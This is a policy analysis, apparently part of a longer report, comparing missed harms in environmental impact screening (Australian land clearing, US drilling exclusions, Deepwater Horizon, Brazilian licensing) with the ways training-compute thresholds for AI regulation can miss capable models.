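Environmental agencies are worse off than the doctors in this example. Forty patients with normal scans had a biopsy, but a screened-out project usually gets a second look only after a complaint or an accident. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, a review of statistical methods, describes a related problem called differential verification, in which patients with normal and abnormal results get different confirming tests. Environmental screening has this problem when a newspaper investigates a screened-out project and the others get an environmental impact statement. The error can then go in either direction.

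There is also no definitive test, like a biopsy in medicine, to show whether a building project is harmful. A full review is itself a forecast and can be wrong. A dangerous project may also do no harm for decades, as a badly built dam can stand through a run of dry years. Researchers therefore tend to count something easier, such as hectares of lost habitat, files that break the rules, or projects that two governments would treat differently. These counts give some evidence about misses, but they don't measure the false-negative rate.

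### Land clearing that never reaches the gate

Australia has some of the best data on harm outside the review system, because satellites can detect forest clearing whether or not anyone reported it. Under the Environment Protection and Biodiversity Conservation Act 1999 (EPBC Act), anyone planning a project likely to have a significant impact on a threatened species must refer it to the federal government. Officials then decide whether it needs a full assessment. The developer makes the first screening decision alone, much as an AI company does when it counts its own training compute.

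*Lots of loss with little scrutiny* (2019) combined satellite data on forest and woodland with maps of potential habitat for 1,638 threatened species, migratory species and threatened ecological communities. It found that landholders and companies cleared more than 7.7 million hectares of this habitat between 2000 and 2017, over 93% of it without referring the clearing to the federal government for assessment.

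In The Conversation's *Environment laws have failed to tackle the extinction emergency*, the researchers say they don't know why so few people refer their clearing. Some may have assessed their own plans and decided the impact would not be significant. Others may have wanted to avoid the fee, which is A$6,577 for a business with turnover above A$10 million, or may never have heard of the law. The main gap seems to be in farming. Only 1.3% of referrals came from agricultural developers, although clearing for pasture is the main cause of habitat loss.

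The share of harmful projects that screening misses may differ from 93% for three reasons. The figure is a percentage of hectares, so a few very large cattle properties could outweigh hundreds of small projects. The maps show potential habitat, so some of the cleared land may have held none of the species in question. The law requires a referral only when the impact is likely to be significant, and some of this clearing presumably fell short of that.

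The true share could be even higher, because a loss inside an assessed area need not come from the project that officials assessed. A mining company might refer a mine to the government, for example, and a grazier might later clear trees on the same land without telling anyone. The Australian Conservation Foundation, a campaign group, makes this point in *Fast Tracking Extinction* (2018), which gives similar figures of about 7.6 million hectares lost, with 10% of the loss inside areas that the government had assessed.

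In *Poor compliance and exemptions facilitate ongoing deforestation*, Thomas, Ward and colleagues (2024) tried to separate clearing that needed a referral from clearing that didn't. They started with about 1.6 million hectares of clearing in northern Australia, almost all of it in Queensland between 2014 and 2020, and excluded patches smaller than 20 hectares. For each remaining patch, they checked whether a law applied, whether an exemption covered the clearing, and whether public records contained any sign of assessment.

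The EPBC Act probably applied to 1.25 million hectares of this clearing. For 78% of that area, the researchers found no evidence of a referral and no exemption from the need for one. Another 14% was probably exempt because it continued an old farming use. Just under 8% had been referred to the federal government.

These figures depend on the assumption that losing 20 hectares of mapped habitat is significant enough to need a referral. The researchers call this assumption conservative. They describe the clearing as "potentially noncompliant", which is fair because only a court could settle each case. The 20-hectare threshold isn't obviously strict. The Conversation reports that two companies were fined A$200,000 in 2015 for failing to refer the clearing of half a hectare of a critically endangered ecosystem. But the habitat maps are coarse, with squares a kilometre wide, and they cover most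 of the country, so some landholders may have cleared 20 hectares of mapped habitat that threatened animals hadn't used in years.

Deliberate evasion is probably only part of the explanation. Thomas and colleagues cite a survey in which a quarter of Australian farmers had never heard of the EPBC Act and more than 80% did not understand their duties under it. Screening that relies on applicants to come forward will miss people who don't know it exists.

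### What the exemptions let through

Queensland's own vegetation law shows how an exemption can cover more than it was meant to. Thomas and colleagues found that exemptions in that law covered 75% of the clearing they studied in the state. Nearly all of the exempt area was "unregulated regrowth", meaning trees that have grown back on previously cleared land. The exemption exists because farmers routinely cut back young regrowth to keep their pasture open. But 82% of the regrowth they cleared under it stood on land that nobody had cleared for at least 15 years. By then it was middle-aged or maturing forest, and some of it may have become habitat again.

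Exempting a project from one law does not exempt it from the others, and this seems to confuse people. Almost half of the clearing in the study complied with at least one law but apparently not with every law that applied. A farmer who learns that the state requires no permit could easily assume there is nothing more to do, when the federal government still expects a referral.

Australia has since narrowed the federal exemption for continuing farm use. Reforms in late 2025 ended it for clearing within 50 metres of a watercourse, wetland or drainage line in the catchments of the Great Barrier Reef, according to National EPA guidance. It is too early to tell how much more clearing will be referred for screening as a result. ACF's *Deforestation Evidence Case Studies* describes a property in New South Wales where 46 hectares were bulldozed for cattle without a referral between 29 December 2025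 and 24 January 2026, after the laws had tightened. Maps mark the vegetation as consistent with two critically endangered types of woodland. A campaign group chose this single case, so it is weak evidence about compliance in general.

### Projects that officials waved through

Federal officials never had a chance to screen any of this harm. Natalya Maitz, a doctoral student at the University of Queensland, led a study of the next step, in which officials decide whether a project before them is likely to have a significant impact. If they decide it is not, the project goes ahead with no further federal assessment and no federal duty to avoid or offset the damage.

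Maitz and her colleagues studied the habitat that referred projects cleared in Queensland and New South Wales between 2000 and 2015. *New study finds EPBC Act assessment decisions are having little effect* (Biodiversity Council, 2024) reports that projects officials had judged unlikely to have a significant impact cleared 8,176 hectares of threatened species' habitat, about half of all such habitat that referred projects cleared. They also cleared 8,206 hectares of migratory species' habitat, some of which may be the same land.

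In a news release from the University of Queensland (2023), Maitz calls the classification system "more or less worthless", because the researchers found no statistically significant difference in how much habitat was cleared under the two kinds of decision. For some species, the screened-out projects caused most of the habitat loss from referred projects: 82% for the tiger quoll, a spotted marsupial predator, and 72% for the grey-headed flying fox.

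Measured by hectares of lost habitat, this screening let about half of the harm through. That figure is much closer to a false-negative rate than the satellite figures are, because it compares what officials sent on with what they let through. But the share of dangerous projects missed could be quite different. A hundred projects that each clear ten hectares destroy as much habitat as one mine that clears a thousand. If officials sent on the mine and correctly judged each of the hundred smaller projects to be minor, they would still let through half of the total loss.

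"Worthless" may also be too harsh because projects that went to full assessment may have cleared less land as a result of conditions officials attached to them. If so, the two groups differed more when they were screened than they did after the clearing, and the screening was better than the comparison suggests. On the other hand, Martin Taylor, one of Maitz's co-authors, points out that neither the law nor the regulator has ever set a number for significance, such as a number of hectares of habitat for a given species. Without one, it is hard to show that any particular decision was wrong.

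About 7% of the cleared habitat was referred to the federal government for review, and about half of the loss from referred projects came from those that officials let proceed without a full assessment. If the same proportion held nationwide, which nobody has shown, only 3% or 4% of the habitat lost since 2000 would have gone through a full federal assessment.

### Exclusions that break the rules

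American auditors have checked whether officials followed the screening rules. In the Energy Policy Act of 2005, Congress created five categorical exclusions for oil and gas work on federal land. One applies to a new well at a site drilled within the past five years. Another applies to a new well in a developed field if an environmental study less than five years old covers drilling there. According to GAO's *Energy Policy Act of 2005* (2009), the Bureau of Land Management used the five exclusions to approve about 6,100 of some 22,000 drilling permits (28%) in fiscal years 2006 to 2008.

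These exclusions lacked the usual check for extraordinary circumstances, such as an endangered species at the site, because the Bureau read the law to mean that its staff should not do it. Staff in three offices went through the checklist anyway in 21 of the cases that GAO examined. GAO had to record this extra caution as a failure to follow the Bureau's guidance.

GAO drew a random sample of 215 decisions from the 26 field offices that had used the exclusions, and followed up on problems with the staff. The sample was too small to support a rate for the whole programme, but the auditors found six types of violation of the law, including these:

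- In 31 cases, an office approved several wells with a document that could lawfully cover only one. The office in Glenwood Springs, Colorado, approved eight wells this way.
- In five cases, officials used the exclusion for previously drilled sites at places where nobody had drilled.
- In one case, officials approved a well in a supposedly studied field with no environmental study to support it.
- In another, officials approved a pipeline eight years after the time limit had run out.

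In 85% of the offices, staff had also failed to follow the Bureau's own guidance, most often by giving too little justification for using an exclusion. GAO found no sign that anyone had intended to evade the law. The Bureau's headquarters had never checked the field offices' decisions.

The audit measured unlawful use, not harm. Eight wells on one gravel pad may do no more damage when approved with one form than with eight. Bureau officials told GAO that a proper review would probably have led to the same approvals. GAO largely accepted this, but noted that the wells might have gone in different places or under different conditions, and that the public would have known more about the effects. The opposite case matters more for a miss rate: an official can apply an exclusion exactly as written and still approve a project that causes a disaster.

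### The Deepwater Horizon well

On 20 April 2010 an exploratory well in the Gulf of Mexico exploded, killing 11 people and releasing about 4.1 million barrels of oil. The Minerals Management Service had approved BP's exploration plan for the site in April 2009 under a categorical exclusion. *The 2010 Oil Spill* (Alexander 2011), a Congressional Research Service report, concludes that the agency appears to have followed its own procedure. The agency normally used exclusions in the western and central Gulf, though the same plan would probably have received a closer review in the eastern Gulf. The law also gave the agency no more than 30 days to decide on an exploration plan, which left little time for a longer review.

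This was a clear false negative, but a full review at that point might not have caught the danger. The agency had already completed two environmental impact statements and an environmental assessment that covered the area. The first of these statements, for the national leasing programme, assumed that a large spill from a platform would release about 1,500 barrels. The actual spill was roughly 2,700 times bigger. Alexander found no discussion in that statement of what would happen if a spill exceeded the assumed size. The agency concluded from this assumption that oil from a deepwater spill would probably not reach places where it could do serious damage, such as beaches where turtles nest. Another review in 2009 that used the same assumption would probably have reached the same conclusion.

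After the spill, the Council on Environmental Quality's *Report Regarding the Minerals Management Service's National Environmental Policy Act Policies, Practices, and Procedures* (2010) recommended that the agency analyse unlikely but catastrophic spills. It also advised reconsidering the exclusions because deepwater drilling had become more complex and riskier. The exclusions dated from the 1980s, according to BOEM, the agency's successor. As with Queensland's regrowth, what the category covered had changed since it was defined.

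One well isn't enough to calculate a miss rate, which requires knowing how many dangerous wells the agency excluded and how many it sent to closer review. People know about this well because it exploded. Another crew may have drilled an equally risky well under the same exclusion without an accident, and that well would count as a success in any tally of accidents.

### The same project under four sets of rules

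Researchers in Brazil took four projects that the state of Minas Gerais had licensed: a hydroelectric plant, a granite mine, a sewage works and a petrol station. They used the data on these projects to invent nearly identical ones in each of three neighbouring states, Rio de Janeiro, São Paulo and Espírito Santo. They filled in the 12 applications, then interviewed agency staff to confirm how each state would probably screen them.

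The hydroelectric plant faced a comprehensive assessment everywhere, but requirements for the other three projects varied widely between states. Minas Gerais authorised the real granite mine one day after the application, for a fee of less than US$400, with no impact study or public hearing. In Rio de Janeiro, a similar mine would probably have needed a comprehensive study, at least one hearing and a fee of US$28,841, and the developer could have waited months or years. Minas Gerais also gave the petrol station its permit in a day, based on the owner's declaration that it met environmental standards. São Paulo and Espírito Santo would probably have asked for environmental studies.

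Part of the reason is that the states measure different things. Minas Gerais sizes a granite mine by its annual output in cubic metres, and Espírito Santo by the area of its proven reserves in hectares. None of the four states routinely considers how vulnerable the surroundings are. The researchers suspected that the differences came more from politics than from geography, and Minas Gerais does have Brazil's largest mining reserves.

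If two states' screens give opposite results for the same mine, and nothing about the two places justifies the difference, at least one screen is wrong, but the comparison doesn't show which. Minas Gerais may be letting harmful mines through, or Rio de Janeiro may be taking years to review harmless ones. Inconsistency therefore gives a minimum for both kinds of error combined, but doesn't show how many are misses. The comparison also covers only four projects, chosen because they were common types, so it can't show how often the states disagree.

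*EIA Screening in Brazil* (Martins, 2026) compares the screening criteria that all 27 of Brazil's state-level jurisdictions used before the country passed a new national licensing law. This is a useful baseline for the next study, but comparing criteria doesn't show which projects later caused harm.

### The case for wide exclusions

People who want more exclusions argue that most of the projects that skip review are harmless, and that reviewing them takes years that a country could spend building power lines and houses. Oil companies told GAO that the 2005 exclusions had cut redundant paperwork and made permits more predictable. Bureau officials added that the exclusions had freed staff for other work. That work could include inspecting operating wells, which may well prevent more spills than writing another report would.

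The invented example supports much of this. Suppose officials sent all 940 screened-out projects to full review, and each review cost $1.4 million, the median that the US Department of Energy paid for an impact statement. The total would be about $1.3 billion, or $165 million for each of the eight dangerous projects. Reviewers would also assess more than 116 harmless projects for each dangerous one, and each harmless project might wait up to two years for permission to start. Few badly sited housing estates do $165 million of damage, so reviewing everything would be a poor use of money in most fields.

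When dangerous projects are rare, most excluded projects will be harmless whatever gate is used, so this fact is almost no evidence that a particular gate works. In the example, 99.1% of the screened-out projects are harmless. If officials had chosen the 60 projects for review by lottery, the expected figure would have been 98%. If they had picked 60 harmless projects and let all 20 dangerous ones through, it would still have been 97.9%. A better defence of the gate is that, in the same table, a project that officials sent to review was about 23 times as likely to be dangerous as one that they let go, so the gate clearly does better than chance.

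The claim about years also depends on what would replace the exclusion. Many officials at the Bureau of Land Management told GAO that a typical use of the 2005 exclusions saved only a few hours of staff time. Without the exclusion, most of these wells would have needed only a short, routine analysis, since the Bureau had already studied the fields. Wildlife biologists and archaeologists did the same analysis either way, but using an exclusion saved them half an hour to an hour of writing. These savings added up in busy offices, which could process more permits in a year. If a closer look at each of the 940 projects took five extra hours, the total would be 4,700 hours, or less than three years of one official's time. That would cost far less than $1.3 billion, but a five-hour look would also catch fewer of the eight.

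The exclusions saved time partly by letting the Bureau skip steps in a normal review. An official in Pinedale, Wyoming, told GAO that a normal review would have required a study of combined effects because the well pads were so close together, but the office could instead approve wells and their roads one at a time. Other officials thought the study redundant because the Bureau had already examined combined effects in its regional plans. The exclusions also spared staff from answering public comments, which sometimes lead the Bureau to change a project. Comments can cause unpredictable delays for an oil company, but they may be a neighboring rancher's only chance to get a road moved.

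Reformers could add that full review doesn't always stop the dangerous projects it catches. In Australia, 99% of the projects referred for habitat loss went ahead, sometimes with conditions, according to The Conversation. If full review prevented the harm in only half of the dangerous projects it caught, the price in the example would double to about $330 million per harm prevented. That is still cheap for a well that could spill millions of barrels, provided that the reviewers consider a spill that large.

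## Why does training compute miss some powerful AI models?

Queensland's exemption for regrowth and the exclusion that covered the Deepwater Horizon well both stayed in force while the projects they covered changed. Thresholds for training compute can become outdated in the same way, and AI changes faster than forests or drilling. Each year, developers can train a more capable model with the same number of operations. They have also found ways to improve a model that add little or nothing to its training compute.

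### The case for compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024) give the best-known defence of these thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They start from scaling laws, which researchers found by training models of many sizes. As training compute increases, a model's loss (roughly, its average error in predicting text) falls at a fairly predictable rate, and models with lower loss tend to do better at practical tasks. A more capable model can do more damage if misused, and its failures do more harm because more people will rely on it. Heim and Koessler therefore treat training compute as a rough proxy for risk.

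Heim and Koessler accept that other measures track risk more closely than compute. Compute's advantages are mostly practical. A developer can estimate it before training starts, while a regulator still has time to ask for precautions, and the calculation takes little effort. The company that rents out the chips can confirm the figure without learning how the model works. Compute also costs money, so a high threshold doesn't affect small developers. Evasion is less worrying too, because a developer who uses less compute to stay below the threshold will normally end up with a weaker model.

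Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, found that models with more training compute scored higher on two benchmarks, which is some evidence that compute is linked to capability. But recent models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4 beat older models trained with the same compute. The comparison also leaves out many of the best models, including OpenAI's o1, because nobody outside the companies had an estimate of their compute.

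Heim and Koessler call compute a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk, and they want regulators to use it only as a first filter. A model above the threshold would come to officials' attention and be tested, and the results would determine which safeguards it needs. The tests can correct a false positive by clearing a harmless model, but they can't correct a false negative because a dangerous model below the threshold is never tested.

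### Better algorithms and better data

Developers can make a model learn more per operation by changing its design, training procedure or training text. If a new method halves the operations needed, a developer can match last year's model with half the compute or build a better one with the same compute, and neither brings the developer closer to the threshold.

Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) shows how large these gains can be. Magic, a small AI developer, matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese open-weight model, with about a fiftieth of the compute, for roughly $0.5 million. (A base model has been through pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text, but not the later stages that turn it into an assistant.) Magic then trained a model with ten times as much compute, roughly 10²⁴ FLOP, for about $4 million. This model predicted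 text better than every open base model Magic could compare it with. Its training compute was a hundredth of California's threshold and a tenth of the EU's upper one, so a regulator screening by compute would have no reason to look at it. Magic measured only prediction, so a finished product built on this model might compare less well.

Models now need less compute to reach a given score, and much of that improvement comes from better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using combinations of public training recipes and public text collections, with one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, better data cut the compute needed for a given score about 12-fold, and better recipes cut it 3.7-fold. A developer who replaces junk web pages with the same amount of good text gets a more capable model with the same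 FLOP count.

### Post-training

After pretraining, developers train a model further to follow instructions, write working code or reason through problems. The main method is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards the attempts that succeed.

When legislators drafted the EU's AI Act, pretraining accounted for 90–99% of a model's total training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining, partly because fine-tuning usually added about 1%, and at most about 14%, in the cases they knew of. But they also cited research suggesting that post-training could improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Suppose a developer pretrains a model with 2×10²⁵ FLOP and adds 14% for post-training. The total is about 2.3×10²⁵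 FLOP, but at those rates the model could perform like one trained with 1×10²⁶ to 4×10²⁶ FLOP without post-training.

*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports figures that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published on 4 December 2026. The scores it cites come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

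| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same pretraining loss, which suggests that OpenAI built them on similar base models, yet o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 was less capable than o3 despite clearly better pretraining. A threshold based only on pretraining could therefore send GPT-4.5 to full review and let o3 pass. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) uses this evidence against an OpenAI proposal to set limits based partly on pretraining loss. The evidence applies equally to limits based on pretraining compute. Reinforcement learning doesn't explain the whole difference, since o1 and o3 also spend longer on each answer.

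Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its capabilities index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. The speedup roughly coincided with the spread of reasoning models and heavy reinforcement learning.

Counting post-training compute, as California does, only partly solves this problem. The total counts every operation equally, but a developer may get much more capability from an operation in reinforcement learning than from one in pretraining. It is also unclear which operations to include. Much of the computation in reinforcement learning goes into having the model produce attempts, and a developer could argue that this is running the model rather than training it.

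### Distillation and reuse

Distillation works because a strong model's outputs are better training data than text from the open web. Web text mixes good answers with bad ones and rarely shows the working. A large model can produce millions of correct solutions with every step written out, and a small model trained on them learns far more per operation. If the large model took 3×10²⁶ FLOP to train and the small one took 2×10²⁴, the small model's own training compute is less than 1% of the large model's, even if it has gained most of the large model's skill at, say, finding software flaws.

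The EU's rule of adding the teacher model's compute to the student's is sound in principle, but developers often distil from another company's model and may not know how much compute its training took. AI companies generally keep that figure secret for competitive reasons.

Training compute can also miss a powerful model when a developer starts from an existing model instead of training a new one. The developer can continue its pretraining on new text, or copy its trained parts into a larger model and train that further, so the larger model begins with what the smaller one learned. Developers can also merge several models by averaging their parameters, which takes almost no training. California adds a developer's later training to the original total, which works when one company does everything and keeps good records. If a second company starts from an open-weight model whose creator never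 published its compute, an inspector at the second company will find only the few operations that company added.

### More computation at the time of use

A developer or customer can also make a finished model more effective by using more compute to run it. The model can reason at length before answering, or try a problem a thousand times and keep the best attempt. Many copies can divide up a large job. This doesn't change the model's parameters, so the extra compute doesn't count as training.

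Counting the compute used to run a model, as well as to train it, wouldn't help much. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token it produces. A model with 400 billion parameters therefore uses about 8×10¹⁷ FLOP to reason for a million tokens, and 8×10²⁰ to make a thousand such attempts. Training that model on 20 trillion tokens took 4.8×10²⁵. The thousand attempts add less than one part in 50,000 to the total, but they could let the model break into a bank's network when it would otherwise fail.

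Whoever deploys a model decides how long it runs and how many copies work together, and can change both at any time. This is a problem for any screening done only once, before release.

### Effective compute

Researchers try to correct for better algorithms with effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in efficiency since a chosen reference year:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency relative to the reference year

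If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, they will be nine times as efficient in 2028 as in 2026. A model trained with 5×10²⁵ FLOP in 2028 would then have an effective compute of 4.5×10²⁶ FLOP relative to 2026, well above California's threshold of 10²⁶, although its actual training compute would be only half the threshold. If legislators chose 10²⁶ because models trained with that much compute in 2026 seemed dangerous, a developer in 2028 could build an equally dangerous model with about 1.1×10²⁵ FLOP, a ninth of the threshold.

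How fast this happens depends on the yearly gain, and estimates vary widely. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* puts the historical rate at a doubling every 16 months. Multiplying Patel and Han's two factors gives a gain of about 1.9-fold a year. A post on the forum LessWrong, *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, argues for about 60-fold a year.

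| Yearly gain in efficiency | FLOP needed after two years to match a 10²⁶ model | Time until a tenth of the compute is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 times (Reason Foundation) | 3.5×10²⁵ | 4.4 years |
| 1.9 times (from Patel and Han) | 2.8×10²⁵ | 3.6 years |
| 3 times (the example above) | 1.1×10²⁵ | 2.1 years |
| 60 times (the LessWrong post) | 2.8×10²² | 7 months |

The highest figure is probably a poor guide to progress at the frontier. A critic replying to the post pointed out that it depends on models such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could match them with much less. This is still a problem for a threshold, because if an inefficient company builds the first dangerous model at 3×10²⁶, a more efficient competitor may match it well below 10²⁶ within months.

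The lowest figures may be out of date. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that a logarithmic measure of OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Larger training runs could explain some of that. So could more code in the training data, because OpenAI measured loss on its own code.

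Training efficiency may not improve at a single rate. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help large training runs more than small ones. In Davidson's invented example, a new design makes a run of 10²⁰ FLOP 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10²⁵ FLOP four times as efficient. Patel and Han's largest runs used only 10¹⁹ FLOP, so their experiments may have missed much of the efficiency that the big companies gained.

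A law could set its threshold in effective compute, which Heim and Koessler consider a better proxy for risk than a plain count of operations, but much harder to measure. This would lose most of the advantages they see in the plain count. A chip supplier can confirm how many operations a developer ran, but to check the efficiency factor, an inspector would need the developer's secret training methods and experiments that compare them with older ones.

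### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on X on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Some took considerably less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish credited algorithms for much of the recent progress and said that people generally overestimate how much compute Anthropic uses.

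The statement covers "most" models, "including ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities", as quoted in a LessWrong discussion started by backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*. backslashN adds that McCandlish later confirmed the figure includes post-training, so the models would be below California's threshold even under its broad method of counting. Vladimir Nesov replied that the strongest Claude models, Mythos and Fable, may still have used more than 10²⁶, and probably Opus 5.5 too. Nesov guessed that the models below the threshold include several earlier versions of Opus, Anthropic's next tier down. If so, California's threshold still covers the most powerful Claude models but misses some that were among the best in the world when they came out.

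In 2025, Anthropic told the academic Ethan Mollick that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, according to a note by Mollick quoted by Willison, a programmer who writes about AI. Anthropic expected its later models to be much bigger, but by McCandlish's account, most of the 2026 models were still below 10²⁶.

Nesov's replies also show how hard it is for outsiders to check a company's count. Nesov had used chip prices, likely profit margins and similar clues to estimate that Anthropic trained its Opus 4 models with about 3×10²⁶ FLOP, but cut the estimate to about a quarter of that after McCandlish's post. Before the disclosure, a regulator using public information could easily have assumed that these models were well above the threshold. Heim and Koessler's claim that outsiders can verify compute holds only if the chip supplier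 gives officials its records.

backslashN worried most about international agreements. Some proposals for slowing AI rely on inspectors who monitor large clusters of chips, on the assumption that a dangerous model needs one. Another commenter concluded that a secret project would be easier to run than those proposals assumed. Nesov thought it depended on how much compute the most dangerous abilities need. If Fable 5 took 3×10²⁶ FLOP and newer methods are three times as efficient, matching it would still take about 10²⁶.

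Kaplan went further than McCandlish. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without slowing its research or using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in any single training run. The developer would still need huge amounts of compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A small training run can therefore be the final step of a research programme that uses far more compute, and a threshold for single runs applies only to that step.

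### The dispute over 10²⁵

Anthropic supported SB 53 and its training compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which it called a starting point. Since publishing a policy framework in June 2026, covered in Constantin's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* (2026), the company has recommended a lower threshold of 10²⁵ for models from large developers. In October it took a draft bill to Congress. *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) says that under the bill, independent evaluators would periodically examine developers and their frontier models, and the government could block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage.

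McCandlish argues that a training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations alone can miss capable models, and says this is why California's law didn't cover the Hugging Face hack. McCandlish also says a lower threshold would probably affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because Anthropic believes it trains models more efficiently and so has more of them between the two thresholds.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, thinks a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs is far too low. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), Sacks wrote that some of the draft's ideas might be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On 30 November, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, Sacks argued that leading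 models use about 100 times as much compute as the threshold, and that large companies can absorb the cost of compliance more easily than small ones.

McCandlish's disclosure four days later weakened the first half of that argument. If some frontier Claude models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, then 10²⁵ FLOP is more than a tenth of what they used. Sacks's figure may still be right for less efficient companies. The second half of the argument doesn't depend on that figure. Compliance costs are largely fixed, so the same evaluation takes a bigger share of a small company's budget. Anthropic could therefore have more models to review than any other company and still gain an advantage over startups.

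To make his case, Sacks would need to show how many small developers train models above 10²⁵ FLOP and what the rules would cost them. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast between 103 and 306 models above the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. That would mean many reviews, but a few large companies presumably account for many of those models. Small developers would also need to be fairly well funded to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, since a run of that size would cost around $40 million at the price Magic paid, though it will get cheaper. If the final bill exempts companies below a revenue limit from its heavier duties, as California does, most startups would avoid those duties until they grew. Sacks's objection would be much stronger if a startup that lightly fine-tunes someone else's open-weight model had to count all the compute used to train that model, because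 thousands of companies do this kind of fine-tuning.

American developers already have to evaluate models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP if they sell them in the EU. Sacks could check how many small companies left Europe or stopped at 9×10²⁴ to avoid the cost, which neither side seems to have done. If hardly any did, an American law at the same threshold would probably add only a modest burden.

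McCandlish showed that some models below 10²⁶ are very capable, but not that they are dangerous enough to need a full review. Anthropic could provide evidence on this by publishing the compute of each Claude model next to its results on tests for biological weapons and hacking. If the models between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ come close to Anthropic's own danger levels, the case for the lower threshold is strong. If only the models above 10²⁶ do, California's threshold is about right for now.

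A proposal to lower the threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations would also have to explain how long the lower threshold would remain useful. The US government first used 10²⁶ in an executive order of October 2023, since revoked. If algorithms have become three times as efficient each year since then, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations in 2023 needs only about 3×10²⁴ in December 2026, so a threshold of 10²⁵ would be looser than the original one was. If efficiency has instead doubled every 16 months, the same model needs about 2×10²⁵, and a threshold of 10²⁵ would be stricter. Heim and Koessler also give reasons for raising a threshold over time. Regulators may learn that models of a certain size are harmless, and cheaper chips will bring more small developers above any fixed number.

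### Staying narrow, or leaving compute behind

Another defence of the 10²⁶ threshold is that SB 53 works because it is narrow. Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, praises the law for requiring disclosure from a few developers instead of requiring many to seek approval. Ziosi and co-authors, in the Carnegie Endowment report on the law, say SB 53 aims first to collect evidence about risks that can guide later laws, because officials who act too early may lock in rules that don't work.

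A law that collects evidence only on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations reveals very little about whether that threshold is right. This is the same verification bias as in the cancer scans. Supporters of a narrow law would have to show that models just below the threshold are safe, which requires testing a sample of them. Reason Foundation itself concedes that a fixed threshold will miss efficient new models while still catching older, wasteful ones, and wants California to keep updating it. Legislators have made updating harder. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the changes that narrowed the bill included dropping models below the compute threshold, raising the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million, and removing the Attorney General's power to adjust definitions by regulation.

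Other proposals use criteria based on the company. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot measure, lists criteria such as a valuation above $10 billion, more than $500 million a year in AI research spending, or more than 500 AI staff, alongside a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) describes a bill that would require the five fastest-moving AI companies to submit monthly safety reports for independent verification.

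A threshold based on research spending suits the development process Kaplan describes, in which most of the compute goes into experiments and little into the final run. A company also can't escape review by training more efficiently. Supporters would have to show that danger comes only from big spenders, and Magic's $4 million run is a reason to doubt that. In November 2026 California officials recommended that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies, regardless of spending, along with independent testing (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). That would cover small developers, but it would bring back the problem of too many projects and too few reviewers unless the baseline is very light.

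Sacks would rather have no approval gate. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports his view that product liability should discipline developers. A company that released a harmful model would pay for the damage afterwards, whatever its training compute. Sacks would have to show that victims could trace the harm to a particular model and that the developer could pay, but a company that spent $4 million on its model could not cover $1 billion in damage.

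Regulators could also test models directly for dangerous abilities, as Heim and Koessler wanted them to do after the first filter. If these tests replaced that filter, they would catch models that became powerful by any of these routes. But someone would have to test every model that might qualify, including the small ones.

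## Which AI projects are exempt by category, and what has that let through?

Some models are never tested or checked against a threshold because a rule exempts everything of their kind. A threshold at least requires someone to measure something, so a developer that has to count its training compute will notice when the total passes 10²⁶ FLOP, even though compute is a crude guide to danger. A blanket exemption depends only on whether a project belongs to the class, so the class stays exempt however much the projects in it change.

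Suppose developers release 100 open-weight models a year. In the first year one of them is dangerous, and three years later twenty are. An official who exempts open-weight models would record 100 models as needing no review in both years. With even a rough capability test, the official would see more models exceed its limit each year and could investigate why.

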